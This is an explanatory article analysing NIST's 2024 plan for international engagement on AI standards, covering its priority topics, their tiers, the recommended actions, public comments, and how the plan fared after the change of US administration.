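# NIST's 2024 Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards (NIST AI 100-5): Its Priority Topics and Recommended Actions

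## What is the plan, and how does it relate to the AI Risk Management Framework?

In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, published *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5). The plan describes how Americans should take part in writing international standards for artificial intelligence. It is meant for companies, universities and civil society groups as well as federal agencies, and it is not binding. It draws on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, which is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI and wants to manage the risks. The plan aims to get experts from many countries to agree on standards, which carry more weight than guidance from a single agency like the AI RMF.

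### Standards and the people who write them

The plan covers only documentary standards, which are texts, and not physical standards, such as a material of known composition that a laboratory uses to check its instruments. NIST takes its definition from a vocabulary guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which defines a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", giving rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard therefore needs both consensus and approval. If an agency consults hundreds of people and publishes an excellent text, that text is still a guideline unless a recognized body has approved it. NIST's slides for a March 2026 webinar, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, apply the same distinction and class NIST's own publications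 for private companies as voluntary guidelines.

Companies mostly adopt standards by choice, though a government can also write one into a regulation or a purchasing contract. AI standards tend to follow the technology because an AI system usually works without a shared interface, whereas two phones need a shared protocol before they can communicate. So far, people have mainly used AI standards to settle vocabulary, set norms for how organisations govern their systems, and make measurements of those systems comparable.

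Experts negotiate these texts in standards developing organisations (SDOs). The busiest one for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. By June 2024 it had published 28 projects and had another 33 under way, most of them on concepts and governance. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. NIST counted only three of the published projects and four of the unfinished ones as focused on measurement, and found none on monitoring or measuring the effects of deployed systems on society.

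Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which the standards associations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2020. It adopts some ISO and IEC texts and writes others to support European law, though as of June 2024 it had published no standards of its own. The European Commission has asked it for standards to accompany the EU AI Act. A company that follows one of these harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. Companies can comply in other ways, so the standards are formally voluntary, but the presumption is an obvious reason to follow them.

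IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has worked since 2016 on standards about ethical issues in technology, and has projects on explainable AI and on the governance of AI within organisations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, mostly deals with using AI to run telecommunications networks. Other SDOs write "vertical" standards for a single sector such as aviation, health care or finance, whereas SC 42 concentrates on "horizontal" ones that apply across sectors.

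In the American system, the government is one participant among many. The United States is home to hundreds of standards development organizations, most of them private, and federal staff sit on their committees with people from industry, universities and consumer groups. The government also funds research, coordinates its agencies and uses standards in regulation and procurement. It relies much more than the European Union or China does on industry and other interested parties to decide the technical content. In a top-down system, as NIST describes it, a government may direct people to develop particular standards, pay for national delegations and host the meetings, which gives it more leverage to use standards for industrial policy and geopolitical influence.

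The comparison is rather loose, because NIST explains the Commission's request to JTC 21 in some detail but gives no example from China, and the European arrangement still leaves the drafting to a standards committee. Private leadership also has drawbacks. People NIST consulted said that most participants in AI standards bodies come from industry, with large technology companies the most active. Small firms often lack the resources to take part, and civil society groups and academics find the procedures opaque. Many commenters also worried about how few participants come from low- and middle-income countries.

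### Where the plan came from

President Biden ordered the plan in section 11(b) of Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to produce the plan, according to *WH EO on AI 8 PRIORITY ACTIONS* (2023), a summary by the University of California's CITRIS Policy Lab. It also suggested that the plan cover terminology, data handling, the trustworthiness and verification of AI systems, and risk management, according to NIST's standards page.

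NIST requested public input in December 2023 and received more than 65 comments on AI standards. It held listening sessions with governments, businesses, academics and civil society groups, and worked with the State Department and other agencies on a draft. It released the draft on 29 April 2024 and received 57 more comments. After revising the text and discussing it with a consortium attached to its AI Safety Institute, NIST published the final version on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. Jesse Dunietz, Elham Tabassi, Mark Latonero and Kamie Roberts wrote the plan. NIST also names Tabassi (2023) as the author of the AI RMF.

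The plan expands on NIST's 2019 *Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Standards and Related Tools*, which covered the role federal agencies should play. The AI RMF also grew partly out of the 2019 plan.

Biden's order named the AI RMF and the US Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology as guides for the new plan. The strategy applies to AI and other new technologies and commits the government to supporting voluntary standards work led by the private sector. It also restates six traditional principles for writing international standards. The work should be transparent, open to everyone, and impartial enough to reach a consensus, and poorer countries should have a real part in it. The resulting standards should be useful in practice and fit with other standards. Most of what NIST says about process in the plan comes from the strategy.

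### The four outcomes

NIST names four outcomes that engagement on AI standards should bring about.

The first is **scientifically sound standards that people can and will adopt**. Since adoption is mostly voluntary, a standard that nobody can implement achieves little. NIST warns that a standard written before the science is ready may be counterproductive or even technically incoherent. Users also have to see a standard as favouring no particular country or technology.

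NIST also wants **standards that reflect the needs of diverse stakeholders around the world**. It recommends performance-based standards, which specify a result and let each organisation choose how to reach it, because small and large firms may need different methods. Views on social questions differ between countries, so NIST suggests starting from agreements that many governments have already signed, including human rights treaties.

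The plan also calls for an open, transparent and consensus-driven process, which is the American model described above. When governments want to require standards, NIST asks them to use international ones wherever these exist, so that companies selling in several countries face fewer conflicting rules.

The last outcome is **stronger international relationships**. Experts who already know one another reach agreement more easily, and NIST expects the contacts made in standards work to help with business and diplomacy later.

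These aims can conflict. Including more people from more countries takes time, and NIST accepts that AI may develop too fast for existing standards processes. Its partial answer is to publish technical reports and guidelines first, which take less time because they prescribe less and usually need less consensus. None of the four outcomes has a target or a date, so it would be hard to show that any of them had not been achieved.

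### What the plan takes from the AI RMF

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST describes the AI RMF there as a "consensus resource", which could be confused with a consensus standard. It is not one, because although the process was consultative, NIST published the text itself and no SDO approved it.

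NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Its practical part has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For example, a hospital thinking of buying a diagnostic model would use Map to work out where the model will operate, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure it would test and track those risks, and under Manage it would decide what to do about them, which might mean not using the model. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and culture the hospital needs for all its AI systems.

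The framework also describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all the other characteristics of trustworthy AI.

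The plan uses this framework in four ways. The loosest is as a source of guiding principles. NIST says the AI RMF guided the plan but doesn't list which of the framework's principles it applied. The choice of topics shows the influence more clearly. Bias, security, privacy and transparency are among the topics NIST calls urgent, and explainability is in a lower tier. This overlap suggests that the framework shaped the list, but anyone listing AI concerns in 2024 would probably have included the same subjects.

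The plan also borrows the term "AI actor" from the AI RMF. NIST defines it in the plan as any person or organisation that performs one of the tasks in an appendix to the framework. The framework itself quotes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which defines AI actors as those with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle. A developer who releases a trained model and a company that puts it to a particular use can see different risks, and NIST observed in the framework that the developer may not be open about how it measured them. One of the plan's urgent topics is transparency among AI actors, which includes how developers should pass on test results, intended uses and facts about training data to the people who depend on them.

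The plan's most substantial use of the AI RMF is as a basis for standards on risk management, alongside two SC 42 standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. All three deal mainly with process, helping an organisation decide who should examine a risk and when, but they give it no agreed number to meet. In 2023 NIST had already noted that there was no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. The plan therefore treats guidance on process as more important while the metrics for performance-based standards are missing. The AI RMF also does not tell an organisation how much risk to accept, and in the plan NIST says that how to determine and apply a risk tolerance still needs foundational work.

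Finally, the AI RMF appears in the plan as one side of a crosswalk.

### Crosswalks against standards

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one document to the parts of another. *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* (2025), by INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, matches the part of Govern on accountability to two clauses of an ISO/IEC document on impact assessment, one on allocating responsibilities and one on approval. The crosswalk for Japan's business guidelines, provided by the country's AI safety institute (Japan AISI, 2024), has an extra column for notable similarities and differences. A company that has adopted one framework can use a crosswalk to see how far that work meets the criteria of the other, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*.

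NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* also covers guidance from South Korea, the OECD and the European Union. NIST cautions that a listing implies neither endorsement nor a complete match between the two documents.

In the plan, NIST calls crosswalks helpful but prefers international consensus standards, which it considers more efficient, more durable and easier for other countries to accept. Ten governments that adopt a single standard need no crosswalks, but if each publishes its own framework, matching every pair takes 45 crosswalks, and a change to one framework can put nine of them out of date.

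The crosswalks have become outdated quickly. In January 2023, NIST mapped the AI RMF to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894. By August 2025, INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) had replaced that table, even though the AI RMF was still at version 1.0.

NIST concedes that international consensus typically takes a long time to reach, which is a reason not to wait for standards. In 2024 there was little international standards work on some important AI topics, so countries and regions had developed their own approaches. NIST recommends finding the ideas that existing frameworks share, taking them to a standards development organization on a faster timescale, and continuing to use crosswalks in the meantime.

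This seems sensible, but it understates how long the meantime could last. Standards need updating as well. SC 42 published its AI terminology standard in 2022 and by June 2024 was already working on an amendment. A standard also makes crosswalks unnecessary only if people adopt it in place of their own frameworks. Five of the entries on NIST's list match the AI RMF to ISO/IEC documents, so those documents have so far led to more crosswalks. One solution would be to put the content of the AI RMF into international standards, which NIST has named as an aim. According to NIST, some standards explicitly referred to the framework by March 2026, though that falls well short of incorporating its content.

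### The framework's unfinished revision

Version 1.0 was still the current AI RMF in August 2026, with a revision in progress. NIST had originally promised a formal review by 2028, but in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*, the web version of the framework's opening pages, records this instruction. By 30 September 2026 NIST had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still listed the framework under the old name.

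NIST has been adding to the framework through "profiles", which apply it to a particular setting or technology. It released one for generative AI on the same day as the standards plan. In April 2026 it released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure, according to its project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The deletions that the White House ordered should not change much for the plan. They do not affect the framework's four functions or its definition of an AI actor. It is less clear whether the seventh characteristic, fairness with harmful bias managed, will remain. NIST could read the instruction narrowly and keep the characteristic, or decide that it falls under diversity and equity and remove it. The plan treats testing AI systems for bias as urgent and ready for standards, so if NIST removed the characteristic, the plan would be recommending work that its guiding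 framework no longer supported.

Changes to the framework would affect the crosswalks more. For example, INCITS's impact-assessment table of August 2025 has a row for the Govern category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST cuts or rewrites that category, someone will have to redo the row.

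## Which topics did the plan call urgent, and how were they chosen?

NIST put eight topics in the plan's top tier, which it labelled urgently needed and ready for standardization. They are terminology, measurement, the origins of digital content, risk management, security and privacy, transparency among AI actors, training data, and incident response. Six more topics are in two lower tiers, mostly because the science was immature or because they depended on standards not yet written. NIST used its judgement to sort the topics against four criteria. It gave no scores and did not rank the topics within a tier.

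### The four criteria

NIST considered how far each topic met these conditions:

- Experts and other stakeholders widely recognise a well-defined need for an international consensus standard.
- Global involvement would make the standard much quicker to write, better, more relevant or more widely adopted.
- Timely delivery would make the standard considerably more useful, for instance because other standards will build on it.
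- The scientific groundwork exists, or researchers could extend it enough to support a technically robust standard.

Companies will probably ignore a standard that a committee writes before the science is ready. If they adopt it anyway, or a government makes it compulsory, it can slow innovation and bring little benefit. But if the committee waits, the technology may have moved on by the time the standard appears, or the leading companies may have built so much around their own methods that the market does not accept a new standard. With its tiers, NIST tried to identify the topics on which a committee could usefully start work.

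NIST seems to have placed most topics based on the state of the science. It calls the topics in all three tiers needed, so need does little to separate them. It also never compares topics by how much they would gain from global involvement, and its description of the top tier omits that criterion, listing only a pressing need, a benefit from faster work and a reasonable scientific basis.

To be ready enough for the top tier, a topic needed existing research that gave a strong basis for standards on only one of its sub-topics. NIST acknowledges that the less mature sub-topics would fit well in the second tier, but says it kept them under the broader headings for ease of explanation.

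This gave broad topics an advantage. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, needed more study, but it is in the top tier because NIST included it under measurement. Datasets for testing AI are also part of measurement, yet NIST made them a separate topic and put them in the second tier. The same criteria could have produced a different list if NIST had divided the subjects differently.

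NIST treated the tiers as provisional. It said urgency and readiness might need reassessing, and that the standards community should think further about how to evaluate readiness rigorously. When NIST reissued the plan in April 2025, however, it made only minor editorial updates.

### The eight urgent topics

| Topic | The need | Ready, in NIST's view | Needing more work | Existing work to build on |
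|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology and taxonomy | Other standards, policy debates and regulations depend on shared terms | Definitions of newer terms such as generative AI, fine-tuning, red-teaming and model openness | None named | ISO/IEC 22989 and its planned amendment; academic papers; work by the OECD and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council |
| Measurement methods and metrics | People need shared tests to discuss capabilities, risks and suitable uses rigorously | Methods that apply to many kinds of test; testing for bias and fairness | Red-teaming; effects on people in realistic settings; how well safeguards work; tests for some risks, such as those to safety | NIST AI 200-2; NIST SP 1270 on bias; ISO/IEC TS 17847 on verification and validation |
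| Origins of digital content | Synthetic content raises pressing social concerns | Possibly metadata recording | Watermarking; detection of synthetic content | Metadata standards already in progress |
| Risk-based management | Existing guidance has to keep up with new technology and suit particular industries | Adopting or revising existing documents | How an organisation should set and apply its risk tolerance | AI RMF; ISO/IEC 23894; ISO/IEC 42001 |
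| Security and privacy | AI brings new kinds of attack on models and their data | Several subjects, including defences against AI-specific threats | None named | NIST AI 100-2 on attacks against machine learning |
| Transparency among AI actors | Deployers and users need facts that only developers have | Model cards, data cards and software bills of materials | Ways for users to report problems back to developers | Research on these forms of disclosure |
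| Training data practices | Developers struggle with data quality, changes to datasets, and identifying data that owners permit or exclude | Adapting existing frameworks to newer datasets and systems | None named | SC 42's working group on data |
| Incident response and recovery plans | Organisations that have plans each follow their own approach | Possibly what counts as an AI incident, and how to identify and share one | How to handle different kinds of incident; fitting general practices to existing rules in each sector | OECD work on defining incidents; practice in cybersecurity, human rights and health care |

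Some of these topics concern documents that developers already produce. A model card describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results, and a data card gives similar information about a dataset. A software bill of materials lists a product's components. A standard could specify what each document must contain, so that a hospital comparing two diagnostic models would find the same kinds of information about each.

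The case for calling terminology urgent is probably the simplest. If one company uses "red-teaming" to mean a week of manual probing by outside experts and another uses it to mean running an automated script, a law that requires red-teaming will require different things of each. NIST expected agreement on such terms to bring wide benefits quickly, because many other documents rely on them.

NIST thought that much of ordinary cybersecurity applies to AI systems. It does not fully cover attacks that exploit machine learning itself, such as tampering with training data or extracting confidential information from a trained model. NIST also asked when privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while exposing less of it, would help.

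The evidence that these topics were ready for standards is uneven. Risk management had two published international standards to revise, and for training data NIST could point to extensive earlier work in standards bodies. For incident response, NIST claimed only that the OECD's work offered "some basis" for a standard, which sounds weaker than the strong basis it said the top-tier topics had. Of the documents NIST cited for measurement, only the bias guidance was finished. NIST had not yet published AI 200-2, and ISO/IEC TS 17847 was only an approved work item, an early stage in the ISO process.

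### Content provenance as an example

Content provenance is information about where digital content came from and how it was changed, including whether AI made it. NIST could easily show the need for standards by pointing to widespread concern about synthetic content. It does not spell out the case for global involvement, but content can cross borders. A photograph taken in Kenya may be edited with software from California and posted on a Chinese social network, and the record of its history is lost if either the software or the network cannot read it. Timing also matters, because camera makers and platforms that have each built their own system will be reluctant to replace it.

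The methods within this topic differ in how well they meet the scientific criterion. Metadata recording attaches a record of a file's origin and edits to the file. NIST thought this might be mature enough for a standard, and work on one had already begun. Watermarking puts a signal into the content itself. Synthetic content detection looks for signs that AI produced the content, and can work even when nobody labelled it. NIST wanted accelerated study of both, including tests of how well they work on text, images, audio and other kinds of content.

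It makes sense that metadata came first, because a committee can agree on a format for recording a file's history much as it agrees on any other file format. Detection is harder to standardize because detectors have to be tested, and the results can change when a new image generator comes out. But anyone can strip metadata from a file, so a metadata standard would do little to stop people who want to deceive.

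NIST was less careful when it announced the April 2024 draft. It listed mechanisms for showing the origin of digital content among the topics "which are ready for standardization," as quoted in a news report from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024), which coordinates the private US standards system. The final plan called only one technique possibly ready.

At least one trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), noticed the difficulty. It endorsed the draft plan's list of urgent topics, but in the same letter it asked NIST to reconsider the many recommended actions on provenance in a separate draft profile for generative AI. It argued that the technology needed more time before anyone endorsed a single imperfect approach. The two positions are compatible if "urgent" means that work should start now, but they are hard to reconcile with a tier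 labelled "ready".

### Why the other topics depend on measurement

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is NIST's term for the methods of checking whether an AI system does what it should. Of the eight topics, TEVV matters most to the others, because the plan favours performance-based standards, which require metrics.

Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applicants. A process standard can require the company to make someone responsible for checking the tool for bias and to keep records of the checks. A performance-based standard might require that the tool's error rates for men and women differ by no more than a set amount. Before writing that requirement, a committee has to agree on how to measure errors, which applicants to test the tool on, and how large a difference to allow. Otherwise two vendors could use different tests and both report good results, and an employer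 would learn very little from comparing them.

In the plan, NIST reasons that standards for testing, evaluation, verification, and validation (TEVV) would supply metrics that define what counts as an effective way of reducing a risk. Until those metrics exist, process standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are used instead. But a company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 closely and still release a biased screening tool, because the standard sets no limit on bias.

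Several other topics have the same problem. A developer can put its test results in a model card, but a buyer can learn little from them if every developer runs a different test. A committee also can't choose a standard test dataset until people agree on what to test and how.

NIST also classed construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is intended to measure, as ready for standards. A model might score well on a medical exam because its training data contained the questions, in which case the score is weak evidence of medical knowledge. A standard could set out what evidence testers should provide against such explanations for tests on any subject. This is a sensible place to start because it doesn't require agreement on a particular score.

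Standards bodies had done little of this work. As of June 2024, NIST counted only 3 of SC 42's 28 published projects and 4 of its 33 projects in progress as measurement. These seven covered the performance of classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories), the robustness of neural networks, data quality, the evaluation of language-processing systems, and benchmarks for the quality of AI systems. Judging by their titles, none of the three published projects dealt specifically with generative AI.

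NIST's count is somewhat strict. It appears to omit ISO/IEC TS 17847, the verification project that NIST cites as a foundation for measurement standards, along with a project on software testing for AI and a published guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems. Adding all three would bring the totals to 4 of 28 and 6 of 33. Measurement would still make up less than a fifth of the committee's work, so NIST's complaint is still valid.

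### The two lower tiers

The second tier is for topics that need more scientific work, or that have to wait for other standards. NIST placed three there.

Measuring the resources that AI models consume is the only one of these topics held back by gaps in the science. Researchers had explored ways to measure energy use, but there was no standard approach, and NIST thought more groundwork was needed before standards work could begin in earnest.

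Conformity assessment, which means checking and attesting that a product, process or organisation meets a standard, has to wait until there is a standard to check against. NIST expected it to become a higher priority as more standards matured, and asked standards writers to make compliance easy to check. Testing and evaluation datasets have to wait for agreement on the tests.

The third tier covers topics that need significant foundational work. One is explainability and interpretability. In NIST's usage, explainability provides information about how a system reached a decision, while interpretability helps a person understand how to act on the output. Researchers had proposed many techniques for explainability but had not established how useful they were or for what purposes. NIST also suggested considering whether testing and transparency could bring similar benefits, which might make a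 standard on explanations less necessary.

Another third-tier topic is human-AI configuration, or how to arrange people, AI systems and organisations so that they make good decisions together. NIST wanted metrics for performance, bias and trust before organisations widely use human-AI teams in critical operations.

The body of the plan also puts the measurement of AI hardware in the third tier. Companies build many kinds of specialised chip, some of which can trade precision for speed, so it is hard to say when one is better than another or uses less energy for the same work. NIST left this topic out of the executive summary, which gives only the tier's other two topics as examples. The omission is a little odd because the topic is relevant to the second tier. A model's energy use depends partly on the chip it runs on, so poor comparisons between chips make it harder to compare models.

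The tiers also poorly matched what standards committees were doing. By June 2024, SC 42 had a committee draft on explainability and interpretability and had approved a project on human oversight of AI. Its document on the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems was further along, as a draft international standard. NIST acknowledged that conformity assessment standards for ISO/IEC 42001 were already under development. Since one ready sub-topic was enough to put a topic in the top tier, conformity assessment arguably belonged there. The case for explainability is less clear, because SC 42's draft set out objectives and approaches, which a committee can describe without knowing which techniques work.

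### How the list held up in the consultation

At least six of the final eight urgent topics were already in the April draft, before the public commented on it. NIST's announcement named content origins and testing. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on NIST's Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* also lists terminology, risk management and transparency among the draft's priorities, and one commenter referred to a section on security in the draft's list of urgent topics.

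Business groups broadly supported the approach. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, agreed with putting topics that have a scientific basis first, and said that standards bodies should not get ahead of the science. TechNet (2024), which represents technology companies, thought the topics very important but stressed that research on them was ongoing. It wanted regulators to treat international standards as guideposts, to avoid locking in methods that later hinder AI development. These groups had an interest in caution, since their members face fewer demands until a standard is written. But TechNet's description of the science was fair, since NIST itself listed sub-topics that were not ready for standards.

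Commenters disagreed more about auditing. In *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Gamboa, 2024), the AI governance company asked NIST to add a standard for auditing how organisations manage AI risks, arguing that common guidelines would make audits consistent and reproducible. SIIA, in its comments on the generative AI profile, cited the lack of standard audit methods as a reason to suggest audits rather than make them a basic requirement. Both agreed that the methods were missing, but NIST's criteria cannot settle how to respond because they do not specify how to weigh a strong need against weak science. In the final plan, NIST did not make auditing a separate topic and left conformity assessment in the second tier.

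The Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry association that fights online abuse, asked for standards on red-teaming and on proving that training data are authentic and intact, and for shared terms to describe abuse and fraud that involve AI. The final plan covers red-teaming, but mostly as a topic that needs more study. It mentions attacks on data integrity but doesn't cover how to prove that training data are authentic, and the vocabulary it singles out does not include fraud terms.

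NIST also received comments from Conjecture, an AI safety company, and the campaign group Control AI. None of the four criteria covers how severe the harm might be, which is a weakness in the method for anyone mainly worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Severity is part of the AI RMF's definition of risk, but the plan's criteria favor topics with mature science, and the science is likely to be least mature for the newest and most capable systems. NIST included tests for some safety risks among the subjects that merit accelerated study, but gave them no priority over the other parts of measurement that were not yet ready for standardization.

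Leaving severity out of the tiers is defensible for standards, because a severe risk does not make a premature standard any sounder. But the tiers were also meant to guide research, where severity should count for a lot. A government deciding which immature science to fund first would want to know which gaps could do the most damage, and it can't learn that from the plan.

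## What did the plan ask people to do, and who can still do it?

NIST made 16 recommendations to everyone in the United States with a stake in AI standards and listed 21 actions for federal agencies, suggesting lead agencies for each. It wanted people to do the technical work, widen participation in it, and persuade other countries to take the same approach. Most of this can still go ahead, because NIST, the State Department or the Commerce Department was a suggested lead for every federal action. But President Trump has rescinded the order behind the plan and closed USAID, the foreign aid agency that was meant to help with the work abroad. The government also now says it wants the United States to dominate international AI standards, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that relies on consensus.

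### What NIST asked of everyone

NIST wanted companies, universities and civil society groups to invest in research on the priority topics and to help write the standards. For a company, this mostly means giving engineers time to take part. Someone who joins an SC 42 project has to read drafts, comment on them and go to meetings, possibly for years. A competitor that contributed nothing can use the finished standard just as easily. NIST suggested that organisations budget for standards work and give staff incentives to do it, which may persuade large firms but does little for small ones.

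NIST also wanted committees to hear from the people who will use a standard. A hospital with no seat on a committee could help decide what a standard should achieve, and later report whether it worked in practice. Most SDOs do not track the effects of their standards after publication. Some can count downloads or sales, but those figures don't show whether anyone follows the standard.

To widen participation in the United States, NIST recommended handbooks, tutorials before committee meetings, and workshops with agencies such as the Small Business Administration. Internationally, it recommended translating important documents, training people from poorer countries, and building a global network of scientific experts on AI standards. It also proposed a "roadshow" at AI conferences, where many people who know AI well know very little about standards development organizations.

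Cost is a harder problem. ISO sells most of its standards, so a university in a low-income country may have to pay to read a text that NIST would like it to adopt. NIST recommended exploring ways to increase access but did not propose a specific one. Free access would reduce standards bodies' income, and NIST did not suggest who should replace it.

To align standards globally, NIST asked people to prefer international standards to national or regional ones and to avoid writing competing, incompatible standards. It also asked experts from different countries to meet and compare their needs and experience. In the meantime, crosswalks, which map one document's terms and requirements to another's, can help. NIST also wanted people to study how standards relate to open-source software. A popular open-source package can establish a common practice among developers without a committee vote, and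 NIST left open how standards development organizations should respond.

### What NIST asked of federal agencies

The federal actions are more specific. These are some of the main ones:

| Action | Suggested lead agencies |
|---|---|
| Give money and expert time to standards projects that fit an agency's mission | NIST, Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Direct research towards the priority topics | National Science Foundation (NSF), NIST, National Institutes of Health, and the Departments of Energy, Defense, and Health and Human Services |
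| Share priorities and views on AI standards between agencies | NIST, DHS |
| Encourage recipients of federal research money to take part in standards work | NSF, NIST |
| Translate key government documents and AI standards | NIST, State |
| Use foreign aid to train and support people from partner countries in SDOs | State, USAID, US Trade and Development Agency, International Trade Administration (ITA) |
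| Write shared principles for AI standards into multilateral diplomatic texts | State, Commerce |
| Build standards into bilateral talks on AI policy and into research partnerships | State, NSF, ITA |
| Extend successful coordination between agencies, such as the use of standards attachés | State, Commerce, USAID |

NIST called all 21 actions high-priority but gave none a budget or a deadline. It suggested itself as a lead for 13 and the State Department for 11. NIST's actions are mostly domestic and include regular meetings of government standards experts and training for federal staff on the rules for joining and leading committees. The State Department is a suggested lead for all five actions on global alignment.

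The AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up to work on the science of safe AI, has only a small part in the plan. NIST recommended building discussions of standards into the institute's international partnerships, but suggested State, NSF and the ITA as leads for that action. It did not suggest the institute as a lead for any action. The plan otherwise mentions the institute only in its opening pages, which give background and note that the institute's consortium discussed the draft.

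### What commenters asked for

Business Roundtable wanted NIST to emphasize the American collaborative model more when working with other governments. It noted that the draft had described top-down systems as slow. In the final plan, NIST still contrasts the American system with top-down ones, but it describes formal standards writing in general as slow, which is fairer because SC 42 doesn't work quickly either.

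The Roundtable also supported what it read as a recommendation to expand resources for SDOs, but the final plan has no such recommendation. It suggests expanding resources for government bodies that facilitate standards development, and asks organisations to support their own participants. An SDO could gain members from this but would not receive money directly.

The Roundtable also asked that new government frameworks be consistent with the AI RMF. NIST did not adopt this as a rule, though it recommended aligning frameworks in general. The Roundtable had also called continued engagement among the safety institutes an important tool for global standardization, and the final plan does include the action on the U.S. institute's partnerships.

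Credo AI got a mixed result too. In its comments, Gamboa asked for these changes, besides the audit standard:

- **Mutual recognition agreements**, under which governments accept one another's assessments. The final plan does not recommend them.
- **Voluntary, anonymised sharing of data on adoption.** NIST recommended exploring ways for adopters to track adoption and share their experience, but said nothing about anonymity.
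- **Workshops for smaller businesses.** These are in the final plan.
- **Help for federal agencies that struggle to apply the AI RMF.** NIST recommended educating federal staff about taking part in standards work, which is a different skill.
- **Definitions of "algorithmic discrimination", "risk assessment" and "AI impact assessment".** None of these is among the terms that NIST singled out.

The omission of mutual recognition matters most for companies that sell abroad, because two countries can adopt the same standard and still each require a separate assessment.

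### The report that fell due after the order had gone

Executive Order 14110 required NIST to report to the President, within 180 days of publishing the plan, on the priority actions the government had taken under it. The report was due on 22 January 2025, but Trump rescinded the order on 20 January.

NIST had also promised an implementation plan describing what it and other agencies would do during those 180 days. In its catalogue entry for the 2024 plan, updated in April 2026, NIST still describes the implementation plan as forthcoming. It is unclear whether NIST finished either that plan or its report to the President. The report need not be public, and NIST could well have had a draft ready two days before the deadline. Without a published version of either document, outsiders have no official account of which of the 21 actions anyone started.

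Agencies could still carry out the plan after the rescission. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress had already told NIST to support AI standards, and the general federal policy on joining SDOs is even older. But the plan lost the deadline and some White House attention that the order had provided.

The new administration kept the plan itself. NIST reissued it on 29 April 2025 with what it called minor editorial updates. If that description is accurate, the recommendations are largely unchanged. The new abstract closely follows a paragraph at the front of the 2024 edition but omits its references to the executive order and the consortium's discussion. The new edition still credits USAID with contributing to the draft. Elham Tabassi, one of the four authors in 2024, is no longer listed as an author. In September 2026 NIST was still listing the April 2025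 edition in its online AI resource centre.

### USAID's closure

USAID stopped running foreign aid programmes on 1 July 2025, and the State Department took over what remained. NIST had suggested USAID as a lead for three actions: training and supporting people in partner countries, giving priority to countries at varied stages of development, and coordinating between agencies. The State Department was also a suggested lead for all three, so each action still has one.

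But the training depended on foreign aid money and on staff who knew the countries concerned. Helping a Kenyan engineer take part in SC 42 for three years requires a budget, while a diplomat can add a sentence about standards to a joint statement with almost no funding. The administration cut much of the funding for that sort of training programme when it reduced foreign aid.

### From safety institute to standards "dominance"

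Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the AI Safety Institute's first renaming, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). A week later, Burkhardt (2025) confirmed in *NIST Announcements* that CAISI would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

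The second renaming seems to have followed Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, in which Trump replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). NIST has been changing its wording to comply. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and "super intelligence" in its name also covers ordinary AI systems.

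The centre now has a more explicit role in standards than the institute had in the plan. According to NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to help industry develop voluntary standards, work with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick had already set dominance as the aim for AI standards in June 2025, before the centre took its current name.

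That aim could undermine the neutrality that NIST had thought a standard needs to be widely adopted. An official from Brazil or Indonesia who reads that the United States means to dominate the process may be wary of its proposals. American experts may then find it harder to win support for a good draft. They need other countries' support because each country's standards body has one vote in ISO, however many companies it represents.

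The change is partly in tone. NIST's 2024 plan was also meant to protect American leadership, and the United States could pursue "dominance" by sending more experts and writing better drafts, which is roughly what the plan recommended. NIST still says it supports voluntary, market-driven international standards. That aim would conflict with dominance if the best technical proposal came from a foreign company, or if other countries agreed on a text that American firms disliked.

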